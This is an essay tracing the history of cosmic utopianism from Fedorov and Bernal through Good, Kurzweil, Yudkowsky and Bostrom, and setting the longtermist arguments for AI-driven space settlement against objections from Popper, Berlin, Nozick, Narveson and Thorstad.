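# Cosmic Utopianism as a Goal of AI Development: The Vision, Its Critics and the Longtermist Replies

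## What cosmic utopianism is, and the older case against utopias

Cosmic utopianism is the view that people should develop artificial intelligence (AI) to reach an ideal or near-ideal civilisation spread across space. This society would be so good that little or nothing could improve on it, and it would extend to other planets and, in most versions, to other stars. Supporters expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every intellectual field, to make this possible by doing the science and engineering that humans could not do in any reasonable time.

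Many people hold one part without the others. Thomas More put his Utopia on an island, and Plato's ideal republic is a city. An engineer who wants a settlement on Mars as insurance against a catastrophe on Earth need not expect the settlers to live better than we do. A company may build superintelligence to cure cancer, or to make money, without any picture of a final society. Someone could also expect all three parts and dread them. Cosmic utopians want all three and think that people alive now should work towards them.

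Much of the intellectual support for cosmic utopianism comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as people alive today, that there may be vastly more of them, and that present choices can change how their lives go. Settling space would make room for even more people, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has based an argument on how many lives the reachable universe could hold. But a person can hold either view without the other. A longtermist may care only about preventing extinction, or think that nobody can say what a good far future looks like, while a cosmic utopian may hope for superintelligence within their own lifetime and for their own sake.

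Critics of the view raise five main objections:

- The knowledge objection: nobody now knows what an ideal society would be. Had the citizens of ancient Athens drawn up the perfect city for all time, they would have put slaves in it.
- The plurality objection: human values conflict, so no single ideal can satisfy them all. A world arranged for people who prize danger and adventure would fail those who prize a quiet life.
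- The harm objection: people can use a vast enough good end to excuse any harm on the way. A government that expected trillions of happy descendants could write off a war that killed millions as a small cost.
- The consent objection: a few people are choosing the future for everyone, and nobody has authorised them to. The staff of a handful of AI companies could settle how people in Lagos or Lima live a century from now.
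- The replacement objection: the imagined utopia leaves out some people, or has posthumans supplant humanity altogether. (A posthuman is a descendant or creation of humanity whose capacities far exceed those of any present human.) On some plans a galaxy full of digital minds would count as a triumph even if the last human family had died out.

None of these has to start from AI. The hope for a perfected civilisation in space predates the computer, as do most of the reasons for distrusting it.

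### Early cosmic visions

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian, taught that humanity has one common task, the defeat of death. He thought science should keep the living alive and resurrect every person who has ever died, with each generation restoring its parents. The Earth could not hold them all, so humanity would have to settle other worlds. Fedorov's disciples published his writings after his death as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. Hardly any later utopia is as inclusive, and his also requires the whole species to work at a single purpose.

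Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), who as a youth read in the library where Fedorov worked, became a provincial schoolteacher and worked out the basic mathematics of space rockets. In philosophical pamphlets of the 1920s, he described perfected beings spreading through the universe and clearing it of suffering, partly by painlessly ending lower and more miserable forms of life, an act he regarded as kindness.

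The closest ancestor of today's visions is a British book, *The World, The Flesh and The Devil* (Bernal, 1929). J. D. Bernal was an Irish-born crystallographer, whom *Worldly Devils* (McCray, 2015) describes as a committed Marxist who trusted rational thought and radical technology to remake society. His book takes up three "enemies of the rational soul". The World is the physical environment, with its limited resources and unpredictable dangers, and Bernal proposed leaving the planet for colonies in space. The Flesh is the body, which he proposed to replace with machinery, piece by piece. He saw these as one programme, because a being that has shed most of its body and its need for oxygen is far better suited to living in space. The Devil is our own desires and confusions. Bernal thought this enemy was the hardest to beat, and that the psychology of his day was hardly more advanced than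 physics in Aristotle's time.

A New Zealand newspaper, reviewing Bernal's book as *The Man of the Future*, told readers that science would cut man adrift from the Earth, take away his body and most of his appetites, and finally abolish his separate individuality. Bernal himself wrote that his scheme was "not so much a fulfilling as a transformation of humanity", which would end in one or more new species. He imagined unaltered humans staying behind on Earth in something like a zoo, managed so cleverly that they would never notice. The replacement objection therefore rests on an outcome that Bernal himself described and did not much mind.

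Bernal had two of the three parts of cosmic utopianism. He lacked the means, because his future minds are human brains joined to machines, and he did not expect machines to do the thinking for us. He opens by distinguishing the future of desire from the future of fate, which he says human reason has never learnt to separate, and he gives his own scheme about an even chance of coming true. Writers on AI still shift between predicting a cosmic civilisation and recommending one.

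### Popper against the blueprint

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher, wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in exile during the Second World War. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*, the rise of fascism prompted him to begin the book, and the origin of totalitarianism is a central concern of it. In 1947 he gave an address in Brussels on the same theme, *Utopia and Violence* (Popper, 1948), which set out most of the argument in a few pages.

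Popper criticizes an argument that he thinks many sensible people accept without noticing where it leads. According to this argument, an action is rational if it makes the best use of the available means to some end, so rational politics must settle its final end, the best kind of state, before it can choose any means. Popper uses the term utopianism for this demand for a blueprint of the ideal society and another of the historical path towards it. Utopian engineering is the attempt to rebuild a society to match these blueprints.

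*The Open Society* argues that planners cannot test such a blueprint. If a government tries a new health insurance scheme and it fails, the damage is limited, and officials can see what went wrong and change it. If planners rebuild everything at once, so many things change together that nobody can tell which measure caused which result. The rebuilding also causes so much hardship for so long that the people in charge learn to dismiss complaints, and they lose the honest reports they need to correct their mistakes.

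Popper also argues that reason cannot settle whose blueprint to follow. A planner cannot learn from social science which society to want, just as a scientist cannot learn from physics whether to build a plough or an atomic bomb. Popper thinks argument about ends can be useful, and he regards his own address as an example of it. But he thinks it will not always bring agreement, and that quarrels between rival ideals then become like religious quarrels. Since the utopian's whole plan depends on fixing the end in advance, he must win over his competitors or crush them.

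The utopian must also keep crushing his opponents, because reaching the goal takes a long time. Rebuilding a society causes upheaval, which changes people's ideas, including their ideas of what is worth having. If the goal changes partway, the sacrifices already made may turn out to have led in the wrong direction. He can keep the goal fixed only by using propaganda, suppressing criticism and destroying the opposition. *The Open Society* draws the political conclusion that a blueprint for the whole of society "demands a strong centralized rule of a few", a line quoted in *The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 review.

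Popper instead recommends piecemeal reform, in which people choose the most urgent evil in their society and fight it directly, for example poverty with a minimum income, epidemics with hospitals or illiteracy with schools. People who could never agree on the perfect society can often agree that a given misery is intolerable, since they can see it or listen to those who suffer it. Protopianism, a later name for improving society one urgent problem at a time without a picture of a final state, is much the same approach.

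Popper's position allows more ambition than his reputation suggests. He defends an international court and police force, and remarks that people have achieved many ideals once declared impossible. He requires that reformers directly attack something people already suffer from, in steps they can reverse if the results disappoint. A project to end malaria using AI would meet these conditions, and a Moon settlement that its founders could abandon might also meet them. Building a machine to make one form of society permanent would violate the requirement of reversibility, even if its designers had kind intentions.

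Two parts of Popper's case are weaker than he suggests. A utopian has to win over or crush his rivals only if his ideal must cover everybody. Someone who wants to live in a perfect commune, and is content for the neighbours to live otherwise, has no need to convert or suppress them. The contrast between concrete evils and abstract goods is also less firm than it seems. Fedorov thought of death as an evil, and it is hard to find a more concrete one. A follower of his could accept Popper's rule of removing concrete evils, campaign against ageing by direct means, and reach the stars by piecemeal steps. The rule also runs into difficulty at the extreme, because, as the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958, a ruler who could painlessly destroy the human race would eliminate all its misery by doing so. Popper offered a guide for public policy and not a complete ethics, so this objection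 does not refute him, but it does show that we want more than the removal of evils.

Piecemeal reform also depends on surviving one's mistakes. Popper opened his Brussels address by warning that the new weapons might destroy civilisation within a decade. Nobody can learn how to avoid such a disaster by trying it on a small scale, and longtermists who worry about extinction work on risks of this kind.

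Popper opposes sacrificing the present for future generations as firmly as any present-day critic of longtermism. He says nobody may treat one generation's misery as a mere means to the happiness of later ones, however great that happiness or however many the generations. One of his reasons is that a rule of sacrificing the present to the future would also sacrifice each future period to the one after it, and what comes last is extinction. This argument works against anyone who always prefers the later generation, but not against someone who counts all generations equally and finds that most people are still to come. Popper himself grants that all generations have an equal right to consideration. The real disagreement is over his further claim that we should never balance one person's misery against another's happiness. Taken strictly, that would forbid a motorway that pleases thousands of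 drivers and makes a few householders wretched. Most people accept some of these trades and refuse others, so the harm objection needs an account of where the limit falls, which Popper did not supply.

### Berlin on values that collide

Popper doubted that people could agree on an ideal, while Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, doubted that a perfect society could exist at all. In 1958 Berlin said that not all good things are compatible, in a text excerpted as *Positive versus Negative Liberty*. The fullest account of how he came to this view is *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, an address he gave in Turin that The New York Review of Books printed in March 1988.

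Berlin found the same assumptions in thinkers from Socrates to the progressives of the nineteenth century: every genuine question has one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and the true answers are all compatible. Machiavelli made him doubt the last of these. A republic on the Roman model needs bold, proud and resourceful citizens, and people who practise Christian humility will not build one or keep it. Machiavelli observes that nobody can have both sets of virtues. He does not condemn the Christian ones, and he offers no higher standard for choosing between the two.

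Berlin denies that this is relativism. If I like coffee and you like champagne, we have nothing further to discuss, but an outsider can understand how a human being might live for a value, even if he would never do so himself. There are many such values, though not infinitely many, and some exclude one another. Strict justice leaves no room for mercy, and spontaneity conflicts with careful planning. Complete liberty for the strong destroys the weak: "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". Berlin therefore calls a perfect whole, in which all good things coexist, incoherent as well as unattainable.

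Berlin foresaw the reply that these conflicts will dissolve in some better world. He answered that the people in that world would not mean by "justice" or "liberty" what we mean, so the values they had harmonised would not be ours. The same answer applies to Bernal's programme. Redesigning people so that they no longer felt the conflict between liberty and equality would, on Berlin's view, replace the people who have the problem rather than solve it. Bernard Williams restated the position in *Conflicts of values*, saying that we cannot conceive of a situation in which all conflict between values had been removed without the loss of anything of value.

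For Berlin, the political danger comes from believing that a final solution is possible. If such a solution would make mankind happy and just for ever, any sacrifice to reach it would be justified, and he lists Lenin, Trotsky and Mao among those who believed this. He quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who wrote after the failed revolutions of 1848 that an infinitely remote end "is not an end, but, if you like, a trap". The deaths are certain, but the ideal people die for stays out of sight. Berlin does not rule out drastic action in desperate situations, but he asks that people take it knowing they may be wrong. His recommendation, which he admits is a little dull, is to avoid extremes of suffering and to keep trading one value off against another.

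Berlin's argument is strong against perfection but much weaker against near-perfection, and careful longtermists do not promise perfection. They speak of a near-best future, meaning one that achieves most of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. A world in which liberty and equality still clash, but where nobody starves or dies at forty, would be much better than ours, and Berlin's reasoning does not rule out aiming for it. He also concedes that people in very different societies agree on a great deal. But judging whether a future has most of the value of the best one requires adding up liberty, mercy, beauty and other values on a single scale, and no agreed scale exists for the conflicts Berlin describes. He thinks people can balance competing claims in concrete cases, but it is much less clear whether they can do so for whole civilisations.

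### Nozick's many utopias

Some conflicts matter less if people who want different things can live apart. Robert Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, built a political proposal on this idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Like Berlin, he starts from the impossibility of realising all social and political goods at once. The difficulty for Nozick, as the Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) explains, is that people differ in which world they would most like to live in.

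He starts with a thought experiment. Suppose that you can create any world you like by imagining it, complete with inhabitants. Each inhabitant has the same power, and may leave your world to create another. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine a different one that they would rather live in and that they think would last. The people in a stable world all regard it as the best available, which is a reasonable thing to mean by "utopia". What you can demand of the others has a limit, because they can always leave and start again without you. An association A will take you in only if

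U_A(admitting you) ≥ U_A(excluding you),

where U_A stands for how well off the association's members are by their own lights. You cannot take out more than your presence is worth to them. You need not accept much less either, since other associations will bid for you, and Nozick concludes that in a stable world each person receives roughly what he contributes, unless everyone there agrees on some other principle of sharing.

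Nozick also rules out designing inhabitants so that they want above all to live in your world. Otherwise you could create contented slaves, who would never leave because no other world could seem better to them. In 1974 this restriction tidied up a thought experiment, but it is now a demanding practical constraint for anyone who plans to fill the galaxy with minds of their own design. The inhabitants' satisfaction would not show that the world is good if its founders had built that satisfaction in.

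In the real world, communities take the place of imagined worlds. People can join, reshape and leave them, but nobody may impose a vision on anyone else. Nozick calls this arrangement the framework, or a "meta-utopia", and gives three arguments for it. First, people differ too much for one kind of life to suit them all. He asks what single society would be best for each person on a list that includes Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Casey Stengel and Emma Goldman. Second, even people who share values weigh them differently, so they will want different compromises. Third, even if there were one best society, nobody could work out its design by thought alone. He compares the attempt to cavemen drawing up the best possible society for all time. He would instead let many communities try many patterns and let members leave the bad ones. He calls this a filter device, as opposed to a design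 device, which requires much more knowledge at the start.

Nozick's framework is the best of the older answers to the knowledge and plurality objections, because it allows for utopian hopes without requiring a single blueprint. Nozick thought people would largely have to realise the framework before they could realise particular utopias stably. This anticipates William MacAskill's "viatopia", an intermediate society on the way to a very good future of a kind not yet known.

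The framework needs a central authority, though, because the actual world falls short of the model in ways that Nozick lists. Real communities impinge on one another, so somebody must settle their disputes. Finding out about other communities and moving to them costs money. Some communities will keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so that they stay, and the freedom to leave is then worth nothing unless someone outside enforces it. Missionary utopians, who want to persuade everyone, and existential utopians, who only want their own community to exist, can both accept the framework. But those Nozick calls imperialistic utopians would force everyone into one pattern, and stopping them takes a common authority with more force than any community that might try conquest.

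In *The framework for utopia*, Bader examines how far the argument holds despite these differences. If leaving is hard, people may stay in a community they dislike, and its stability is then evidence only that leaving is hard. Stability is even weaker evidence if members stay because someone threatens them. So staying is evidence of a good community only when members can leave freely and easily. Bader also explains why the framework cannot please everyone. People may have preferences about the community they live in, about how other people live, and about the rules that bind all communities. Everybody's preferences of the first kind could in principle be satisfied together. The others could not, since a man who wants the whole world to share his religion can have his wish only if others give up theirs. The framework therefore satisfies the preferences that can be satisfied jointly and overrides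 the rest. Bader thinks this is a principled reason to restrain imperialists, though an imperialist community may exist as long as it leaves its neighbours alone. He concedes that people can choose their association but not the framework. He also denies that any of this establishes Nozick's own minimal state, which does little beyond protecting people from force and fraud, because many states that provide more would also leave room for utopian experiments.

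Space has room for more communities than Nozick could have wanted, and a group that no one else wants to live with could have a planet to itself. But leaving gets harder with distance. A child born in a settlement several light years from its nearest neighbour did not choose to join it, and may have no way out. An authority that protected her right to leave would have to act across that distance quickly enough to matter, and be strong enough to overrule whoever governs the settlement. The consent objection would then apply to the authority itself, because someone has to set it up and write its rules, and nobody could escape those rules by emigrating.

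## How superintelligence became the route to utopia, 1965 to 2013

After the Second World War, computer scientists took up the idea of machines that do the thinking, which Bernal's scheme had lacked. In 1951 Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists this among the early statements of the idea.

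I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wanted ultraintelligent machines built soon. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, though many writers date it to 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine".

### The intelligence explosion

Good's ultraintelligent machine is what later writers call a superintelligence. Designing machines is one of the things it would do better than any human, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

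The argument shows that a clever enough machine could improve on its own design. It does not show that the improvements would keep coming. Suppose that every unit of improvement lets the machine find k further units. The total improvement is then

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is one half, this adds up to 2 and the process levels off. If k is 1 or more, the sum grows until the machine reaches a physical limit. Yudkowsky began *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) from Good's 1965 paragraph, treated it as a question about the returns on reinvested intelligence, and called it an open problem.

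Good's idea changed what people with cosmic hopes had to do first. Fedorov's followers would have had to defeat death and then work out space travel. After Good, one could hope to build a single machine that would do both. But success now depended on controlling that machine, a problem Good mentioned only in passing.

### From a conjecture to a movement

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the idea of intelligent machines with Bernal's idea of replacing the body. His *Mind Children* (1988) describes a robot surgeon that copies a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer, checking each copy against the living tissue before removing that tissue. The book's title refers to intelligent machines, which Moravec regarded as humanity's offspring. He expected them to take our place and was content with that. He also estimated the computing power needed to match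 a human brain, and Bostrom later used estimates of this kind in his calculations.

The word "singularity" came into general use through a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recalled John von Neumann speaking of an approaching "singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge took von Neumann to mean ordinary technical progress. Vinge himself considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity, so a rocket programme or a cure for ageing could not bring it about by itself. Without such intellect, he thought, we would get only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He did not assume that the singularity would be good for us.

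In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that computing gets exponentially cheaper because each generation of technology helps to build the next. He expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and put the singularity at 2045. Intelligence would then, he predicted, spread outwards and turn the matter of the universe into something that thinks. Many of his readers could expect to be alive in 2045, so they could hope for this future for themselves and not only for remote descendants.

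Meanwhile the extropians had formed a community around these ideas. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the magazine *Extropy*, named after an invented opposite of entropy, in 1988. Extropianism is the view that people should use reason and technology to overcome ageing, the limits of the human mind and confinement to the Earth, without limit on how far they go. Some critics have since traced the movement's ideas to eugenics. The movement was libertarian and rejected plans for a perfect society in its published principles, which puts it closer to Nozick's framework than to Bernal's single programme for the species. The economist Robin Hanson wrote for the magazine about minds copied into computers, and he, Bostrom and the young Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the extropians' mailing list.

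As a teenager, Yudkowsky argued in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996) that creating something smarter than ourselves mattered more than any other project, because a smarter mind could solve problems we can't, including poverty and death. He used the term Singularitarianism for the view that people should work to bring about superintelligence instead of waiting for it, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to do so. At first he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and act on it, and that the only task was therefore to build one quickly. He gave this up over the next few years. From *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) onwards he worked on how to give such a mind good goals, and in 2004 he proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a plan for a superintelligence to act on what humanity would want if it knew more.

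By 2001 the movement had a method and a timetable. But most of its literature gave people little reason to care unless they already wanted to live forever in space.

### The arithmetic of astronomical waste

Bostrom, then at Oxford, offered such a reason in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He starts from the fact that stars are burning and nobody is using their light. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support happy lives. Each second we delay settling the universe therefore loses the lives that a second's worth of starlight would have supported, and Bostrom tries to count them.

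He mentions an existing estimate for our part of the universe, of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but declines to use it because it assumes that a civilisation could put all the lost energy to good use, which no known technology comes close to doing. Instead, he multiplies the number of stars by the number of minds each could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. One published design for a computer built around a star would perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, so one star could run 10²⁵ simulated minds. For readers who doubt that a person could exist on a computer, he also supposes that 10¹⁰ biological humans could live around an average star.

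| | Simulated minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10¹³ |

The last row assumes that a life lasts a century, or about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds. Bostrom's figure for biological humans, "over 10¹³", is correct. For simulated minds he rounds up to about 10²⁹ and later writes "more than 10²⁹", which is about three times too high. He says the exact numbers do not matter, and an error of this size is unimportant. Counting simulated minds instead of biological humans raises the total by a factor of 10¹⁵, so anyone who thinks that software cannot be conscious has to use the far smaller biological figure.

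Settlers could not fill the supercluster quickly, since it is more than a hundred million light years across. This does not affect the sum, because setting out one second sooner would bring every later stage forward by a second and give the finished civilisation one more second at full size before the stars go out.

These figures seem to tell us to develop technology as fast as possible. Bostrom considers that conclusion and rejects it, because we might destroy ourselves and never settle anything. Let T be the number of years for which the stars remain usable and p the probability that we succeed in settling them. Suppose a delay of d years would raise that probability by Δ. The delay is worth having if

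(p + Δ)(T − d) > pT, which means d < TΔ / (p + Δ).

If T is one billion years and Δ is one percentage point, the right-hand side is at least 10 million years, because p + Δ cannot exceed 1. Bostrom says that a percentage point of risk reduction is worth a delay of "over 10 million years", which holds because galaxies last for several billion years. The formula also implies that a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it raised our chance of success by one in a hundred million.

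The number of lives per second has dropped out of the formula, so it has no bearing on whether to go fast or carefully, though it still matters when comparing securing the far future with, say, famine relief. For anyone who wants as many good lives as possible, *Astronomical Waste* is an argument for patience. Later writers have changed the meaning of the phrase accordingly. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that they typically use it for the loss from failing to expand, rather than from expanding late.

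### Who has to accept the conclusion

A total utilitarian holds that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. Bostrom's argument depends on three parts of this view: that a happy life nobody ever lives is a loss, that the ten-trillionth happy life counts for as much as the tenth, and that a life a billion years from now counts for as much as one today.

Bostrom thinks these assumptions can be loosened a good deal. Well-being might include friendship, noble character or beauty as well as pleasure. Some goods, such as diversity, might grow more slowly than the population, as long as other important goods keep pace. He also says the argument still holds with "some degree" of discounting for time, but the discount would have to be very small. If well-being counts for 1% less with each year that passes, and our chances of success are at least even, raising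 those chances by one percentage point is worth a delay of only one or two years. Most utilitarians reject this kind of discounting because a person's pain is no milder for coming later, but the figure of ten million years depends on their being right.

Bostrom then considers person-affecting views, on which we have obligations only to people who exist or will exist whatever we do. Our actions now change who meets whom and which children they have, so very few people in the far future fit that description, and in practice these obligations are to people already alive. Bostrom estimates that sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years in total. He puts this loss in the same range as those from world poverty and disease. On these views, preventing extinction would be very important but would not come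 before everything else.

Some people alive today might survive to enjoy a cosmic civilisation, if medicine or superintelligence came in time. Bostrom thinks it overconfident to put the chance below 1%. If a person can turn resources into a longer and richer life without limit, even a 1% chance has enormous expected value. Someone with this view has to weigh the risk that a new technology kills everybody against the certainty that people will die waiting for it. In another paper, Bostrom puts the death rate at 150,000 people a day.

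Within this framework, the argument for haste comes from concern for people now alive, while the trillions of future people are a reason for caution. People who want superintelligence soon because it might save their parents or themselves are reasoning consistently with the paper. But they cannot also cite the 10²⁹ lives, because those lives don't count on a person-affecting view.

### How stagnation became a catastrophe

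Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as one that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so the term covers more than extinction. He sorts dangers by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal.

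The definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life rather than human beings, so machines or posthumans outliving us and flourishing would not necessarily count as a disaster. The second half of the definition also covers outcomes other than death. Bostrom divides existential disasters into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (human life goes on, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman), shrieks (a posthuman world that realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable) and whimpers (a posthuman world that gradually loses what we value). His examples of crunches include a world government that freezes technology and "technological arrest", in which the engineering proves too hard.

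Bostrom stated explicitly that, under his definition, failing to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster, so we could not avoid one without technology. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) he kept the idea but changed some of the terms. He now described existential risk as threatening humanity's potential for "desirable future development". He also replaced the crunch with "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible.

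By Bostrom's definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if all nations freely agreed to stop at roughly today's technology, even if nobody died early because of the agreement or regretted it. This would be so even if they cured the common diseases, shared the wealth and lived in peace until the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable.

The 2002 paper also proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. If avoiding such disasters is our first duty, and never becoming posthuman is such a disaster, then becoming posthuman is a duty and no longer just a hope. Bostrom argues for the first premise at length, while the second follows from his definition. A total utilitarian can also defend the second premise, because a civilisation that stays on Earth forgoes nearly all the lives in the table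 above. Other people may agree that extinction would be terrible without thinking that a contented Earth would be comparably bad, and for them the definition assumes what it needed to prove. *The Future of Humanity* sorts possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. By Bostrom's definition, the first three are all catastrophes if permanent.

The definition also ranks disasters in a way that many readers find repellent. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as endurable, since humanity could recover, though he adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, draws on Hannah Arendt's account of how totalitarian states could strip people of their entire political being. It argues that such people have lost their existential condition, even though the species survives. A defender can answer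 that the category is meant to measure permanence, not wickedness. That is a fair defense of a classification, but maxipok turns it into a ranking of what to work on, and Bostrom accepts that states might one day have to use force for maxipok's sake.

His categories include one of the critics' main fears, that a small group could control the first superintelligence and choose its goals. The resulting world might reflect only that group's peculiar values, and Bostrom lists this outcome among the shrieks. Building superintelligence can therefore cause an existential disaster as well as prevent one.

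He nevertheless wanted superintelligence early. He argued that it could advise on policy and speed up defences against other dangers, and that we would have to face its own dangers at some point anyway. His main example was nanotechnology, specifically self-copying machines the size of bacteria that might consume the biosphere. If those were coming, it would be better to have superintelligence first. He was repeating Good's opening claim, but with an argument for it. Wanting superintelligence early is also compatible with the patience of the 2003 paper, because if the date hardly matters for its own sake, we should develop these technologies in the safest order.

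An undated forum post, *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, applies the point about stagnation to present policy. It argues that a global pause on AI research carries an existential risk of its own because it makes permanent stagnation more likely. The argument's strength depends on how much more likely, since by Bostrom's arithmetic almost nothing is lost if a pause ends after ten or even a hundred years. It therefore requires some reason to think that a temporary pause would become permanent, but governments have abandoned many bans that they meant to keep.

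### The letter from utopia

None of this describes what a posthuman life would be like. Bostrom (2008) tries to in *Letter from Utopia*, a letter to a present-day human signed "Your Possible Future Self". He drafted it around 2006 and was still revising it in 2020.

Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" (2008) is written as a letter from a posthuman to present-day humans. The posthuman asks the reader to remember the best moment of their life, and says that this moment is no closer to posthuman experience than the word "sun" in yellow ink is to the sun. It says it has read all our libraries in the blink of an eye and experienced human life in slums, palaces and sweatshops. It also says that our words for happiness are inadequate to describe what it feels.

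To reach utopia, the letter says, its reader must bring about three transformations. The first is to secure life by fighting infection, violence, cancer and above all ageing, and eventually by moving the mind into something more durable than a body. The second is to expand the mind beyond that of any human genius and add faculties we lack, since a missing faculty can cut us off from a whole region of value, as the lack of music does. The third is to elevate well-being by changing the parts of the brain that produce suffering and pleasure. These transformations resemble Bernal's campaigns against the Flesh and the Devil, but the letter has no equivalent of his campaign against the World because it does not mention settling space. It does not mention superintelligence by name either, though it says that some of its writer's contemporaries are artificial persons whom we might one day create.

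The letter anticipates some of the older objections. It offers no blueprint, timetable or roadmap, and it says that utopia is neither a place nor a form of social organisation, so Popper's case against planning a whole society largely doesn't apply to it. The writer fears that pursuing utopia will bring out the worst in us, and advises us to go easy on "paradise-engineering" until we are wise enough to do it well. But the letter also says that guilt, in utopia, is the knowledge that "we could have created Utopia sooner", and it ends with the plea "Please, help us come into existence!"

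"Letter from Utopia" (2008) is a plea from someone who claims to be a later phase of the reader. If that were true, the reader would have an ordinary interest in helping. But most people who read the letter that year will probably die before anyone can do what it describes. The writer also pleads for other possible people, but they are strangers to the reader and will miss nothing if they never exist. Their plea can move us only if we already think that creating happy people is a reason to act.

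The writer's delight is also weak evidence, because Nozick's worry about inhabitants who were built to be content applies equally to people who rewire their own capacity for pleasure. Bostrom makes the case in ordinary prose in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, where he argues that some posthuman ways of living would be extremely worthwhile and that becoming posthuman could be good for a human being. Many people could accept both claims, but neither implies that humanity has to become posthuman.

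### Objections to the arithmetic

The "lives lost" in Bostrom's calculation are lives that never begin, and many people think we have no duty to begin them. A couple who choose not to have a child wrong no one, even if the child would have been happy. Yet if they knew the child would live in constant agony, they would have a strong reason not to have it. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson had summed up the first judgement in the slogan that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. If he is right, we may ignore everything listed in the table above.

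The usual reply is that neutrality is hard to state consistently, and the philosopher John Broome gave the best-known version. Suppose a couple may have no child, a child with a fairly good life, or the same child with a very good life. If adding a happy person is neither better nor worse, each of the last two options is exactly as good as having no child, so they must be as good as each other. But the very good life is plainly better. Defenders of neutrality can say that having no child is not exactly as good as the other options, because no precise comparison is possible. This restores consistency, but it leaves them with little to say when a choice involves both new people and small losses to existing ones. The asymmetry is awkward too, because if miserable lives count against a future and happy ones never count in its favour, even a wonderful future with a few miserable people would be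 worse than no future at all.

I find neither side's costs decisive, and a reader may reasonably keep the asymmetry and pay them.

The second objection concerns tiny probabilities. At 10³⁸ lives a century, a settled supercluster would contain 10⁴⁵ lives over a billion years. A project with one chance in 10³⁰ of securing that future would save 10¹⁵ lives on average, over a hundred thousand times the present population of the Earth. A total utilitarian who goes by expected value should fund it rather than rescue everyone now alive. Almost nobody believes this, and since no one can measure a probability of one in 10³⁰, anyone with a wild enough story could demand our money. Bostrom's claim that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing is open to this objection.

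Longtermists mostly answer that the real probabilities are not tiny. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. If he is anywhere near right, a serious international effort might cut the risk by a percentage point or more, and people buy insurance against much smaller dangers. This is a good defence of the effort as a whole, but it works less well for a single donor or researcher, whose own contribution may change the odds by an amount nobody can estimate. The argument also makes the astronomical numbers unnecessary, since a 25% chance of disaster would deserve urgent attention for the sake of people already alive.

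David Thorstad, a philosopher, made a different criticism in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He lets future lives count in full and asks how many of them we should expect. A forum post, *Summary: High risk, low reward*, describes his simplest model, which discounts each century by the chance that extinction has already happened. Let every century be worth v if humanity survives it, and let the risk of extinction be r in each. The expected value of the future is

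v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20% per century, that comes to four centuries' worth of value. If all of this century's risk were removed and the risk in later centuries stayed the same, the total would rise to v/r, or five centuries' worth, a gain of one century. With a risk of 1%, the total would rise from 99 centuries to 100, again a gain of one. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth only as much as the century itself, however high the risk is. People who think the danger is greatest usually also think the work of reducing it is most valuable, but in this model they are mistaken.

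One reply is that later centuries will be worth more than this one because there will be more people. If value rises in a straight line (v, 2v, 3v and so on) and the risk stays at 20%, removing this century's risk is worth 5v. If value rises with the cube of time, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in all directions at a steady speed, removing the risk is worth about 600v. Both gains are large, but far smaller than 10⁴⁵ lives.

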